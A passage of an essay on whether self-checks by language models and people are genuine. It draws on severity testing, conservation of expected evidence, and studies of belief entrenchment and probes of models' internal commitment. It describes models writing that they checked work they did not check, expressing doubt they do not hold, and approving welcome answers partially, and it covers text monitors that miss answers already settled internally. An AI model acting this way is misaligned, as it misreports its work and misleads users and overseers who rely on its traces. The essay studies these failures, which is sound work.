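Their figures also show that severity depends on the result. Only 5.4 percent of wrong answers received nine favorable verdicts, so an answer with nine has passed with a severity of 0.946. About 65 percent of wrong answers received at least one, so an answer with exactly one has passed with a severity of 0.347. Severity therefore differs from a test's power, which is its probability of rejecting a false claim and is fixed before anyone sees the result. *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, the Bactra Review's review of Mayo's 1996 book, includes a correction from its reviewer,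 who had confused the two. If a check can only pass or fail an answer, however, the severity of a pass equals the detection rate.

### Answers that could not have been false

Most of the checks in the experiments described so far concern mathematics, where sensitivity has a problem. The number 397 is prime in every possible world, and the standard theory of counterfactual "if" statements treats any statement with an impossible condition as true. "If 397 were not prime, the coin would not have landed on 'prime'" is therefore automatically true, so a coin toss that lands on "prime" would count as a sensitive check that 397 is prime.

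Melchior considers one repair, judging the method on similar claims as well. A coin that happened to be right about 397 would soon be wrong about other numbers. He objects with an invented case. In 1950, René belongs to a sect that believes every theorem on a historical list, which gives no proofs. The list contains the theorems that Pierre de Fermat proved and his "last theorem", which nobody had yet proved. Everything on the list is true, so René's method never goes wrong on similar claims either. Yet it would be odd to say that René knows the last theorem, let alone that he has checked it.

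Melchior's own solution is to allow impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been, such as one in which Fermat's last theorem is false. He thinks that in the nearest such world, the theorem would still be on the list and René would still believe it. René's method therefore counts as insensitive, which is the right verdict.

Danilo Šuster, another of Melchior's critics, argues that Fermat was too good a mathematician to have written the theorem down if it had been false, in which case René's method is sensitive after all. Šuster also has general doubts about impossible worlds. Melchior replies that Fermat probably lacked the tools to prove the theorem, so he could have believed it whether or not it was true. As for the general doubts, both sides agree that some statements with impossible conditions seem true and others seem false. On the standard theory, they are all true, so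 its defenders have to explain why so many seem false.

The disagreement about René shows a weakness in Melchior's solution, because it is hard to say which impossible world is nearest. Self-checks can avoid this problem because the solver's answers could have been wrong, even though 397 is necessarily prime. A solver that calls 397 prime might also wrongly call 391 prime, and the detection rate measures how often the check would catch such mistakes. Mayo similarly assigns the probability to the method and does not use possible worlds.

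This approach also covers René's case. His list contains no false theorems, so it doesn't show how well he detects them. If someone gave him a copy with a false theorem added, he would believe it too, so his detection rate would be zero.

### Which errors count

A detection rate is an average over a set of errors, and it can change greatly with the choice of set. For example, a checker might test whether a number is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Of the 320 composite (non-prime) numbers below 400, it misses only 289, 323, 361 and 391, so its detection rate is almost 99 percent. But most of those 320 numbers are obviously not prime because they are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Of the other 30, it catches 26, or 87 percent. The only one of those 30 between 380 and 400 is 391, which it misses, so its detection rate on that subset is zero.

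Peter Baumann raises a related problem. People often can't say exactly what method they are using, so it may be unclear what that method would have done in other cases. Melchior answers that the method is whichever one the checker intends to use. Any remaining difficulty is practical, because someone who fully knew their own intentions could resolve it. This may settle which method the person used, but not which errors to judge it by. The division method above is fully specified, and its detection rate still ranges from zero to 99 percent depending on the errors considered.

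Gardiner and Zaharatos suggest a way to choose, using the relevant alternatives view. On this view, evidence for a claim must rule out the relevant ways the claim could be false, but not the others. They use sensitivity to define "ruling out" and safety to decide which errors are relevant. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. In their example, a wrestler named Ronda wants to know whether she still weighs less than 117 pounds. Her scale reads 113. She can guard against a broken scale by using a second one, or by weighing a dumbbell whose weight she knows. She can't rule out that both scales are accurate for everything except her, but this is so far-fetched that she can ignore it.

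Šuster makes a similar proposal, and Melchior tests it on a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has "exotitis", an invented, extremely rare disease. The doctor looks only at the statistics and concludes that the patient doesn't have it. If remote possibilities don't matter, the doctor has checked whether the patient has exotitis, which Melchior thinks is clearly wrong. Once that is the question, a good method must be able to detect the disease, however rare it is. Šuster replies that a doctor who combined statistics with observations of the patient would have checked to some degree, though perhaps not well enough for the patient's family. Melchior answers that such a doctor has instead checked how *likely* the disease is.

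Melchior is right about the doctor who uses only statistics, because this doctor would miss every patient who has exotitis. The rarity of the disease belongs in the odds before the check, since the detection rate concerns only patients who have it. Ronda's case is different because scales that misweigh only her would be rare even among the cases in which she is over 117 pounds. The detection rate depends on how common each type of error is among the wrong answers, not on how rare wrong answers are overall.

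The chance that a wrong answer passes is therefore a weighted average over the types of error that the solver makes:

P(pass if wrong) = sum over types of (share of wrong answers of that type × chance that this type passes)

Suppose 15 of the solver's 20 wrong answers are slips in arithmetic and 5 come from misreading the question. The careful checker redoes the arithmetic and catches all 15 slips but only 1 of the misreadings, which gives its 80 percent detection rate. Now suppose it checks a different solver, also right 80 percent of the time, that makes 5 slips and 15 misreadings. The checker is just as careful as before, but at the same rates it catches only 8 of the 20 errors because most of them are misreadings, and a pass raises confidence only to 0.86 instead of 0.95.

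Baumann argues that we always check a claim against some alternative. When we check that Peter cleaned the kitchen, for example, the alternative might be that someone else did. Melchior accepts that many checks have a specific alternative in view, but not that all do. Someone who looks in the fridge for milk just wants to know whether there is any. Baumann's view is the more useful guide for self-checks, because "the model checked its answer for arithmetic slips" is much more informative than "the model checked its answer".

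### Severity and Bayesian evidence

In Bayesian statistics, evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is the standard measure of that evidence. If the ratio measures how much evidence a pass provides, severity might seem to add nothing.

Mayo argues that a test's severity does add something to the evidence, in a reply to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend a Bayesian account. As she quotes them, the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under two competing hypotheses, so once the data are in, it makes no difference whether the test was severe. They think severity matters when choosing which hypotheses to test.

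One of their examples compares the hypothesis that 90 percent of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second and so favors the first by an infinite ratio. Mayo objects that one white swan is hardly evidence that 90 percent are white, since seeing one would be unsurprising even if the true figure were 30 percent. A hypothesis can fit the data far better than one bad rival and still be poorly tested. The ratio for a pass avoids this problem as long as "wrong" covers every way of being wrong, because right and wrong are then the only possibilities.

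Her other main objection is that the ratio can leave out how someone found the evidence. In the drug trial, the ratio for the lucky subgroup is the same whether the analysts chose that group in advance or after trying dozens of others. A self-check can involve the same kind of search. Suppose a model re-derives its answer, and each attempt agrees with a right answer 90 percent of the time and with a wrong one 20 percent of the time. One attempt that agrees has a ratio of 4.5 and raises confidence from 0.80 to 0.95. But if the model makes up to five attempts and shows only the first one that agrees, a wrong answer passes 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^5) and a right one almost always. The true ratio is then about 1.5, so confidence should rise only to 0.86.

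A Bayesian can reply that the mistake is leaving out part of the evidence. If the reader knows about the search, the evidence is that at least one of up to five attempts agreed, which has a ratio of 1.5. If the trace shows every attempt, the reader has more evidence to use. For example, two disagreements followed by an agreement have a ratio of about 0.07, which lowers confidence from 0.80 to 0.22.

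The remaining dispute is about cases where the whole record is available. Mayo points out that researchers who keep collecting data until a result looks significant will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Many Bayesians think the reason for stopping is irrelevant once the data are in. But Mayo accepts that the danger is limited when there are only two specific hypotheses, fixed in advance, and one of them must be true. The probability of getting a likelihood ratio above *c* in favor of the false one is then less than 1 in *c*. Checking whether an answer is right or wrong, with known detection and false-alarm rates, is close to this case. The Bayesian calculation and the severity requirement therefore agree for self-checks, as long as the probabilities account for everything the checker did, including attempts it did not show.

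Confidence and severity still measure different things. If the weak checker passes an answer from a solver that is right 98 percent of the time, confidence is 0.98. If the careful checker passes an answer from a solver that is right 60 percent of the time, confidence is 0.88. The second answer is less likely to be right but much better tested, because its check had a severity of 0.80, compared with 0.20 for the first. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the confidence figure, but severity is the better measure of the check.

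Mayo would also question the starting point of these calculations. She discusses a case from Gardiner and Zaharatos in which security footage shows 99 of 100 prisoners attacking a guard. Officials pick one prisoner, Ryan, and charge him on the grounds that he is 99 percent likely to be guilty. Nothing they have done could distinguish a guilty Ryan from an innocent one, so the charge is not severely tested. Mayo adds that the 99 percent describes the group and doesn't imply that Ryan himself has a 99 percent chance of being guilty. By the same argument, a solver's 80 percent record does not give each of its answers a 0.80 probability of being correct. Bayesians treat the figure as a reasonable degree of confidence for someone who knows nothing else about the answer, as the table above does.

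### From the method to a single check

A detection rate describes what happens over many checks, but a reader usually wants to know about one. Mayo argues that error rates matter even for a single case, because they show what the method was capable of detecting in that case. These must be the rates of the method actually used. Rubin (2025), summarizing her view, notes that error probabilities must be relevant to the inference at hand and that selective reporting makes a procedure less capable of severe tests.

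Self-checks make this hard because a model can use the same words to describe different methods. A model might really do the divisions in half of its checks and only write that it did in the other half. If the real divisions catch every error, its overall detection rate is 50 percent. A reader who can't tell the two kinds of check apart should raise their confidence in an answer from 0.80 to 0.89 after a pass. Yet no single check had a 50 percent chance of catching an error, because half were certain to catch one and the rest couldn't.

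A real check can also miss an error. The careful checker approves 4 of the 20 wrong answers, using the same method that catches the other 16. On Mayo's account, those four answers passed with the same severity as the right ones. On Melchior's account, the checker did not successfully check that they were right, because the method did not indicate the truth. But Melchior allows that "checking" can also refer to the activity, successful or not, and in that sense the checker did check them.

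Success can distort the judgment in the other direction. Baumann describes a chemist who sees a substance catch fire, looks up a chart that lists only phosphorus as igniting under those conditions, and announces, "It's phosphorus. I just checked." Baumann thinks this is ordinary checking, even though the chart would have led to the same answer if the substance had been something else. Melchior replies that if only phosphorus can ignite in this way, the method is sensitive after all, and if other substances can too, people would no longer say that the chemist had checked. He suspects that a correct result makes people generous about the method. Before the result is known, nobody would describe using a method that always gives the same answer as checking.

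One can usually only infer what a particular check by a person would have done with a wrong answer. An experimenter can test this with a language model by inserting a wrong answer in the text just before the check and rerunning the check many times. The share of runs in which the model rejects the wrong answer estimates how severe that check was, but the estimate is good only if the model treats the inserted error as it would treat one of its own.

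## The view that a real check moves confidence in either direction

When the careful checker approves an answer, confidence should rise from 0.80 to 0.95. On the third view, this gain is legitimate only if a rejection would have lowered confidence. Someone who knows beforehand that they will end up more confident whatever happens is not checking. This requirement concerns how a reasoner uses the result, so someone who runs an excellent test but ignores the outcome does not meet it.

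### Why the average cannot rise

A check that can only pass or reject an answer leads to one of two later levels of confidence. The expected later confidence weights each by its probability:

P(pass) × P(right if passed) + P(reject) × P(right if rejected)

The first product is the probability that the answer is right and the check passes it, and the second is the probability that the answer is right and the check rejects it. The check must do one or the other, so the two products add up to the probability that the answer is right, which is the confidence before the check.

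The careful checker passes 80 of the 100 answers, and confidence in those should be 0.95. Of the 20 it rejects, 4 are right, so confidence should fall to 0.20 after a rejection. The weighted average is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80.

Mathematicians call this the law of total expectation. Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, call it "conservation of expected evidence", a name coined by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. If the careful checker checks answers from a solver that is right 98 percent of the time, a pass raises confidence only from 0.98 to 0.996. A rejection, which happens 6.5 percent of the time, lowers it to 0.75.

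A reasoner can therefore be right to keep an answer that has failed a check, since the answer here is still 75 percent likely to be correct, but it should be less confident in that answer. Suppose a model adds up a column of figures twice. If it would treat a matching total as confirmation, it can't dismiss a different total as a slip in the second attempt and stay as confident as before.

### Arranging good news

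Perhaps a person could get around this by choosing what evidence to collect. Bernhard Salow (2018), in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He could talk mostly to people who are likely to praise him. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly suggested that people who want to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

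Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the claim's expected support after the inquiry is greater than its support now. He argues that nobody can knowingly set up such an inquiry, because knowing how the evidence was selected changes what it shows. A juror who hears only the prosecution should expect incriminating facts whether or not the defendant is guilty. Those facts should raise the juror's suspicion only if they are more incriminating than what a prosecutor could usually find. Similarly, a creationist book with weaker arguments than expected should leave its reader more confident in evolution. A trace that contains only arguments for the model's own answer should raise a reader's confidence in that answer only if the arguments are stronger than what the model could usually find.

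People can still manipulate their own beliefs. In Salow's example, someone prints the case for a claim in a clean font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans. If this works, it does so by exploiting a weakness in how the reader responds to evidence. Salow also sets aside plans that rely on forgetting something, and cases where a person's own action is evidence for the claim.

Choosing when to stop can't guarantee support for a hypothesis either. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and someone tosses it until heads are ahead. They will always finish with more heads than tails, but Salow points out that 50 heads and 49 tails are better evidence that the coin is fair than that it is biased. If the biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and the two possibilities start out equally likely, a head on the first toss raises confidence in the bias only from 0.50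 to 0.55. If heads first take the lead on the eleventh toss or later, confidence in the bias falls.

Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), objects to theories of justification that allow what he calls "no-lose investigations". Before such an investigation begins, the investigator:

1. has no justification for believing the claim;
2. knows that the investigation will not justify believing that the claim is false;
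3. knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

In Titelbaum's example, the King of England hears from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumor is true and convincing inventions if it is not. The rumor is true, and so are the stories. Titelbaum thinks it absurd that the stories could justify the King in believing the rumor, since he ordered evidence in its favor. Telling a model to explain why its answer is correct is similar, because the model can produce an explanation whether or not the answer is correct. A driver who tests a fuel gauge by rereading it is also running a no-lose investigation, since the second reading can't count against the gauge.

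A search that finds no mistakes doesn't prove that the work is sound, but it is evidence of soundness if the search would probably have found a mistake, had there been one, by the time it ended. Because finding a mistake does prove the work faulty, the search can look like a no-lose investigation in reverse, one that could lower confidence in the work but never raise it. Titelbaum's definition accordingly refers to a particular time at which the investigation is over.

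### Knowing what one's evidence is

Salow's argument depends on what he calls the access principle, which says that people can always tell from their evidence what it does and does not include. Externalists about evidence deny this. They think that seeing a red wall can give someone conclusive evidence that the wall is red, even though a white wall under a red light would have looked the same. Someone looking at the white wall would lack that evidence and be unable to tell that they lacked it.

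Salow imagines fishing for compliments by asking a friend, who knows whether Salow is popular, to paint a white wall red if he is and to shine a red light on it if he isn't. If externalists are right, looking at the wall would give Salow conclusive evidence that he is popular if he is, and no evidence either way if he isn't. Salow thinks this obviously wouldn't work, so he concludes that the externalist account of the evidence is wrong.

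In a second case, Salow can read the hand of an unmarked clock only to within one minute. The friend sets the hand to 53 if Salow is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. Suppose he starts with a confidence of 0.50 that he is popular. If the hand is at 53, he can rule out nothing and stays at 0.50. If it is at 52, he can rule out 54, which accounted for half of the probability that he is unpopular, so his confidence rises to 0.67. The same happens at 54, where he can rule out 52. His expected confidence after looking is therefore 0.58, and his confidence rises only if he is unpopular.

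Salow shows that, under the usual assumptions of Bayesian theory, the access principle rules out biased inquiries, and any failure of the principle makes one possible. If people can always tell what evidence they have, the possible results divide into groups that don't overlap, as "pass" and "reject" do. The calculation for the careful checker then applies. On the externalist account of the clock, the groups overlap, because a hand at 52 and a hand at 53 give different evidence, but the evidence from each is compatible with both positions.

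An externalist can accept this result and allow biased inquiries, as Nilanjan Das does in *The Value of Biased Information*. In one of Das's cases, someone is 99 percent sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5 percent chance that it is white under a red light and a 0.5 percent chance that it is ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. Looking at the wall and smelling it will raise the person's confidence in every case. If everything is as it seems, confidence rises to 100 percent. If the wall is white, the smell still shows that it is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood and raises confidence to about 99.5 percent. If the wall is ordinary wood, looking still shows that it is red, which rules out the white wall and raises confidence by the same amount.

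As a result, free evidence is no longer always worth having. In Das's example, this person chooses between a sure 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both red and sandalwood. Before inspecting the wall, they value the bet at 0.99 and so prefer the sure payment, but after inspecting it they will always prefer the bet. By their judgment before the inspection, they should therefore choose without inspecting the wall.

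Other philosophers look for a different way to respond to evidence. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow accepts that externalists could deliberately delude themselves if they used conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for revising confidence, and considers what other rule they might use. In *Accurate Updating*, Schultheis argues that externalists must give up either conditionalization or the idea that the rational rule is the one with the highest expected accuracy.

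Self-checks avoid most of this trouble. The checker can read a written verdict of "pass" or "reject", so if it takes the verdict as its evidence, it knows what evidence it has. But Salow's argument is about collecting new evidence. He leaves open whether people could bias "armchair inquiry", which means working out what their existing evidence supports. Dividing 397 by 7 is armchair inquiry. His proof also assumes a person who knows every logical consequence of what they know, and so would never need to check whether 397 is prime. The calculation for the careful checker doesn't need this assumption, because it uses only how often right and wrong answers pass.

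Kevin Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable shifts of opinion can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning it is unclear how one should respond to it. He thinks searching one's own mind often gives evidence that is ambiguous in only one direction. Someone asked whether a string of letters can be completed to form a word will be sure if they find one, but won't know what to make of finding none. Searching one's own work for errors is similar, since finding none could mean the work is sound or the search was poor.

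A forum reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, objects that the ambiguity disappears if the person has a probability for each combination of whether there is a word and whether they find one. For a self-check, these probabilities can be calculated from the solver's accuracy and the checker's detection and false-alarm rates. The reply therefore seems right for a checker with a known record, but Dorst's argument is harder to dismiss when a model checks an unfamiliar kind of problem and has no such record.

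### After finding one error

A reasoner that finds an error often corrects it and carries on, but the error is also evidence about the steps nobody has checked.

Suppose an argument has 25 steps and the expected error rate is 5 percent per step. A Beta(1,19) distribution describes the uncertainty about the true rate, and is equivalent to having seen 20 earlier steps, one of them wrong. A checker that makes no mistakes then examines five of the argument's steps. Each wrong step adds 1 to the first number in the distribution, and each right step adds 1 to the second. The expected error rate is the first number divided by the sum of both.

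| Result of checking five steps | Distribution | Expected error rate in the other steps | Chance that the other 20 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet checked | Beta(1,19) | 5% | 49% |
| No errors | Beta(1,24) | 4% | 55% |
| One error | Beta(2,23) | 8% | 29% |

The expected rate falls slightly if the checker finds nothing, which happens 79 percent of the time, and rises more if it finds an error. Averaged over every possible result, the expected rate stays at 5 percent.

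Before the check, the chance that all 25 steps were right was 43 percent. After the checker finds and corrects one error, the chance is only 29 percent, because 20 steps remain unchecked and now look less reliable. The corrected argument is better than the original, but it deserves less confidence than the original did before the check. A reasoner that assumes the argument is now right because the error was fixed is raising its confidence when it should lower it.

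How far a check moves confidence depends on how well the reasoner already knew the error rate. If 10 of 200 earlier steps were wrong, finding one error in five more steps raises the expected rate only from 5 to 5.4 percent. The type of error also matters. A reversed sign in one step is a good reason to look for other reversed signs, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model misread the question.

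### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' opinions move in predictable directions as the models reason. A martingale is a series of values in which the expected next value always equals the present one. By the law of total expectation, a rational reasoner's confidence should behave like this. The researchers measured confidence in a claim before and after a step of reasoning, and fitted a straight line to many such pairs:

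change in confidence = *M* × earlier confidence + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, the model's confidence in claims it already favored tends to rise relative to its confidence in claims it doubted, a pattern the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, two claims with confidence levels of 0.80 and 0.30 will on average be 0.55 apart after one more step, up from 0.50.

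The models answered forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and questions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They also decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned either alone or in a debate between two copies of the same model. Some received no special prompt, some a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, and some a "prior-conforming" prompt that told them to stick to their initial view. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read the reasoning and rated the confidence it expressed from 0 to 1.

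The table gives scores for models reasoning alone. The averages are over the six models.

| Model and prompt | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no prompt | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1, no prompt | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3, no prompt | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no prompt | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout, no prompt | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
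| Llama 4 Maverick, no prompt | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| Average, no prompt | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Average, critical thinking | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Average, prior-conforming | 0.062 | 0.112 | -0.002 |

Of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain, 51 had a positive score. The three negative scores all came from the prior-conforming prompt in paper review, although the researchers designed that prompt to increase entrenchment. They report an average of 0.086 for paper review across all three prompts, but this matches their individual scores only if the minus signs are ignored. With the signs, the average is 0.057. Asking for critical thinking reduced entrenchment in forecasting but made almost no difference in the other domains.

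Debate gave mixed results. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed reliably from zero. In paper review, debate scores averaged 0.143, higher than the average for models reasoning alone.

He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. In forecasting, groups of answers with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. For models reasoning alone, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. The relationship held when the researchers controlled for model, prompt and type of reasoning, but this doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the inaccuracy.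 They acknowledge that they did not show the same link for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves inconsistent.

Random mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If the judge rates the earlier confidence too high, the change that follows looks too small, which lowers the slope. A consistent bias could still matter, for instance if the judge rates any concluding passage as more certain than an opening one. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two human raters, who each rated only about 20 problems.

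A more serious limitation for self-checks is that the slope can miss a uniform drift in confidence. If a model became 5 points more confident in every claim it examined, the constant would be 0.05 and the slope zero. A model that treated every check as confirmation would show this pattern, so anyone using the score to evaluate self-checks should also look at the average change.

### Confidence inside the model

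The Martingale Score uses the confidence that a model expresses in words. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues compared a model's words with its internal activity. They predicted the final answer from unfinished traces in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's internal activity. The researchers trained it on traces cut off at random points, and it learned which words carried the most information about the coming answer.
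- In forced answering, they interrupted the model and made it choose an answer immediately.
- A monitor, which was another language model, read only the text so far and named the answer the model had committed to, if there was one.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model has settled on an answer that its text does not yet reveal. The researchers measured the difference in how the two methods' accuracy changed over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, a test of mostly factual knowledge, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate almost from the start and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, both improved gradually and at nearly the same rate, so the reasoning seems to have helped the model reach its answer. The contrast between the tests was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with a difference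 of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

The difficulty of a question depends on which model is answering it. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe for the smallest model in the DeepSeek-R1 family was near chance at the start of the trace and improved sharply only in the second half.

These probes predict the answer that the model will give, whether or not it is correct, so they can show a model settling on a wrong answer. The signal that Li and colleagues used could not. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 was answering a question about Python 3, and the probe's confidence in an answer that follows Python 2 rose to 90 percent. At step 38 the model considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. In another trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90 percent from the start and didn't change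 while the model went through all four options three times.

Boppana and colleagues then looked at points where the text changed direction, through backtracking, a sudden realization or a reconsideration. In 215 of the 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. Changes of direction occurred in 2.0 percent of steps in these confident traces and 4.5 percent in the rest. The researchers take this as evidence that such changes are genuine. It suggests that models write them more often when they are unsure, but the confident traces still had almost half as many per step, so some expressions of doubt come with little or no internal doubt.

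The timing was less clear. The researchers looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer, and checked whether the model backtracked within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, backtracking was twice as common after a jump as at other times on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, backtracking seemed to come before the jumps. The results also depended heavily on the size of the jump and the number of steps allowed. Backtracking is thus some evidence that a model was uncertain about the question, but not that its confidence moved at that point.

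A genuine check can leave a model's confidence almost flat. If a model is 95 percent confident, and right 95 percent of the time at that level, even a perfect check will usually raise its confidence by only 5 percentage points. The confident group also excludes, by definition, any check that overturned the answer, as do the steps that Li and colleagues called confabulated.

### Passing the average without checking

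A reasoner that never changes its confidence meets the average condition. The following table shows why the condition is not enough, using a solver that is right 80 percent of the time. The "warranted" columns give the share of answers that are right after each result.

| Reasoner | Confidence after a pass | Warranted | Confidence after a rejection | Warranted | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
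| Careful checker, updating correctly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Careful checker, never updating | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Empty checker, always reassured | 0.95 | 0.80 | none | none | 0.95 |
| Coin-tosser who trusts the coin | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Comparing average confidence after a check with confidence before it exposes only the checker who runs an empty test and is always reassured. It misses the careful checker who runs a good test but never updates on the result. It also misses the checker who tosses a coin, whose rises and falls in confidence balance exactly even though the coin contains no information about the answer. A genuine check therefore needs confidence to move by the right amount after each result. That amount depends on the likelihood ratio for a pass or a rejection, which is calculated from the detection and false-alarm rates.

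Measuring a change in confidence also requires choosing between the confidence a model states and the confidence its internal activity indicates. A model can write that it is unsure while a probe, a classifier applied to its internal activity, finds it more than 90 percent committed to an answer. In such a case, the model's stated confidence falls and then recovers, but the probe's reading doesn't change. Stated confidence matters more to a user deciding whether to trust the answer. The probe is more useful for finding out whether the check affected the model, although it shows only what a classifier can extract from the model's activity.

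Predictable updates can also come from poorly calibrated initial confidence. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.60 in claims that are true 80 percent of the time and 0.40 in claims that are true 20 percent of the time. Sound checks will on average move the first group up to 0.80 and the second down to 0.20. The Martingale Score would then be 2, far higher than any score that He and colleagues found, even though the model's confidence became more accurate. In their forecasting results, higher scores went with worse forecasts, so poor initial calibration is unlikely to explain most of the entrenchment in that setting. They have no comparable evidence for ChangeMyView, where the questions have no agreed answers and models reasoning alone had their highest average scores.

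A checker can be biased even when its confidence after each result matches its overall record. The partisan checker passes 87 answers, of which 76 are right, and rejects 13, of which 4 are right. Confidence of 0.87 after every pass and 0.31 after every rejection matches that record and averages 0.80 across the 100 answers. But the checker approves every welcome answer, so those approvals warrant confidence of only 0.80, while its approvals of unwelcome answers warrant 0.97.

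## The view that a real check treats welcome and unwelcome answers alike

The partisan checker catches more than twice as many errors as the weak checker, but it catches none that lead to answers it wants. On the fourth view, it is not really checking those answers, however good its overall record.

On this view, a checker should be as likely to catch a mistake that supports a favored answer as one that counts against it. If an analyst at a drug company drops a minus sign, for example, the chance of noticing shouldn't depend on whether the mistake makes the company's drug look better or worse.

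### Separate detection rates

Anyone who knows which answers a checker favors can calculate its detection rate separately for welcome and unwelcome answers. The table gives both rates for the four invented checkers, assuming that the careful one treats both kinds of answer alike.

| Checker | Detection rate, all errors | Welcome errors only | Unwelcome errors only | Welcome errors left | Unwelcome errors left |
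|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 80% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Weak | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Partisan | 45% | 0% | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| Empty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Much of the requirement to treat welcome and unwelcome answers alike looks like a special case of severity, applied to errors in both kinds of answer. A partisan checker would miss errors in a welcome answer, so its approval of one is no better evidence than the approval of an empty checker, which would miss errors in any answer.

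The empty checker treats all answers alike and catches no errors, so equal treatment alone does not make a check genuine. A check can also be useful despite a small difference in treatment. A checker that caught 95 percent of errors in unwelcome answers and 80 percent of errors in welcome ones would fail the criterion, but it would check welcome answers much better than the weak checker does.

A difference between the two rates matters when someone combines many answers. Suppose the 100 answers are measurements of the same quantity. Ten are 1 unit too high, which the partisan checker likes, and ten are 1 unit too low. The weak checker leaves eight errors of each kind, which cancel out. The partisan checker leaves ten high measurements and one low one, so the average is 0.09 units too high, assuming it spoils no correct measurements. It has removed more errors than the weak checker but made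 the average less accurate. Taking more measurements would not help, because nearly all the remaining errors are in the same direction.

The rates also have to cover the whole procedure, including the rule for accepting an answer. For example, someone with nine verdicts per answer, as in the experiment by Samanta and colleagues, could reject an unwelcome answer if any verdict was negative, but a welcome one only if all nine were. This procedure would favor welcome answers even though each verdict was fair.

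### Motivated skepticism in people

Psychologists call the habit of examining unwelcome conclusions more critically than welcome ones "motivated skepticism". Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested it in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one experiment, in which they told people that a saliva test would detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip, which was ordinary paper that never changed color, and waited. Some had been told that a color change would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they had the deficiency. Those who had been told that a change would mean they were healthy waited longer before they accepted the result.

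In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. Decision Science News reports that people who liked him kept looking for something good to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few cards.

Everyone in the saliva experiment saw the same unchanging strip, so the difference in waiting time came from what the result would mean. But most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so a sign of illness was less likely to be correct as well as less welcome. A person with no preference might have waited longer just because the result was less likely to be correct.

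In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested how people check their own arguments when they think someone else wrote them. In the second of two experiments, 174 people gave quick answers to five logic problems. They then wrote an argument for each answer and could change the answer while doing so. Finally, they saw each problem again with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant.

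For one problem, the researchers told each participant that they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented the real answer and its argument as someone else's. Afterwards, 46 percent said they had noticed the switch. The table covers 86 of the others and shows how often they rejected valid and invalid answers to that problem. Its last column gives the ratio from the discussion of severity, where 1 means that acceptance is no evidence that an answer is right.

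| What the participants were checking | Rejected if invalid | Rejected if valid | Ratio for an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own quick answer, while writing an argument for it | 20% | 24% | 0.95 |
| Their own answer and argument, presented as someone else's | 69% | 43% | 1.9 |

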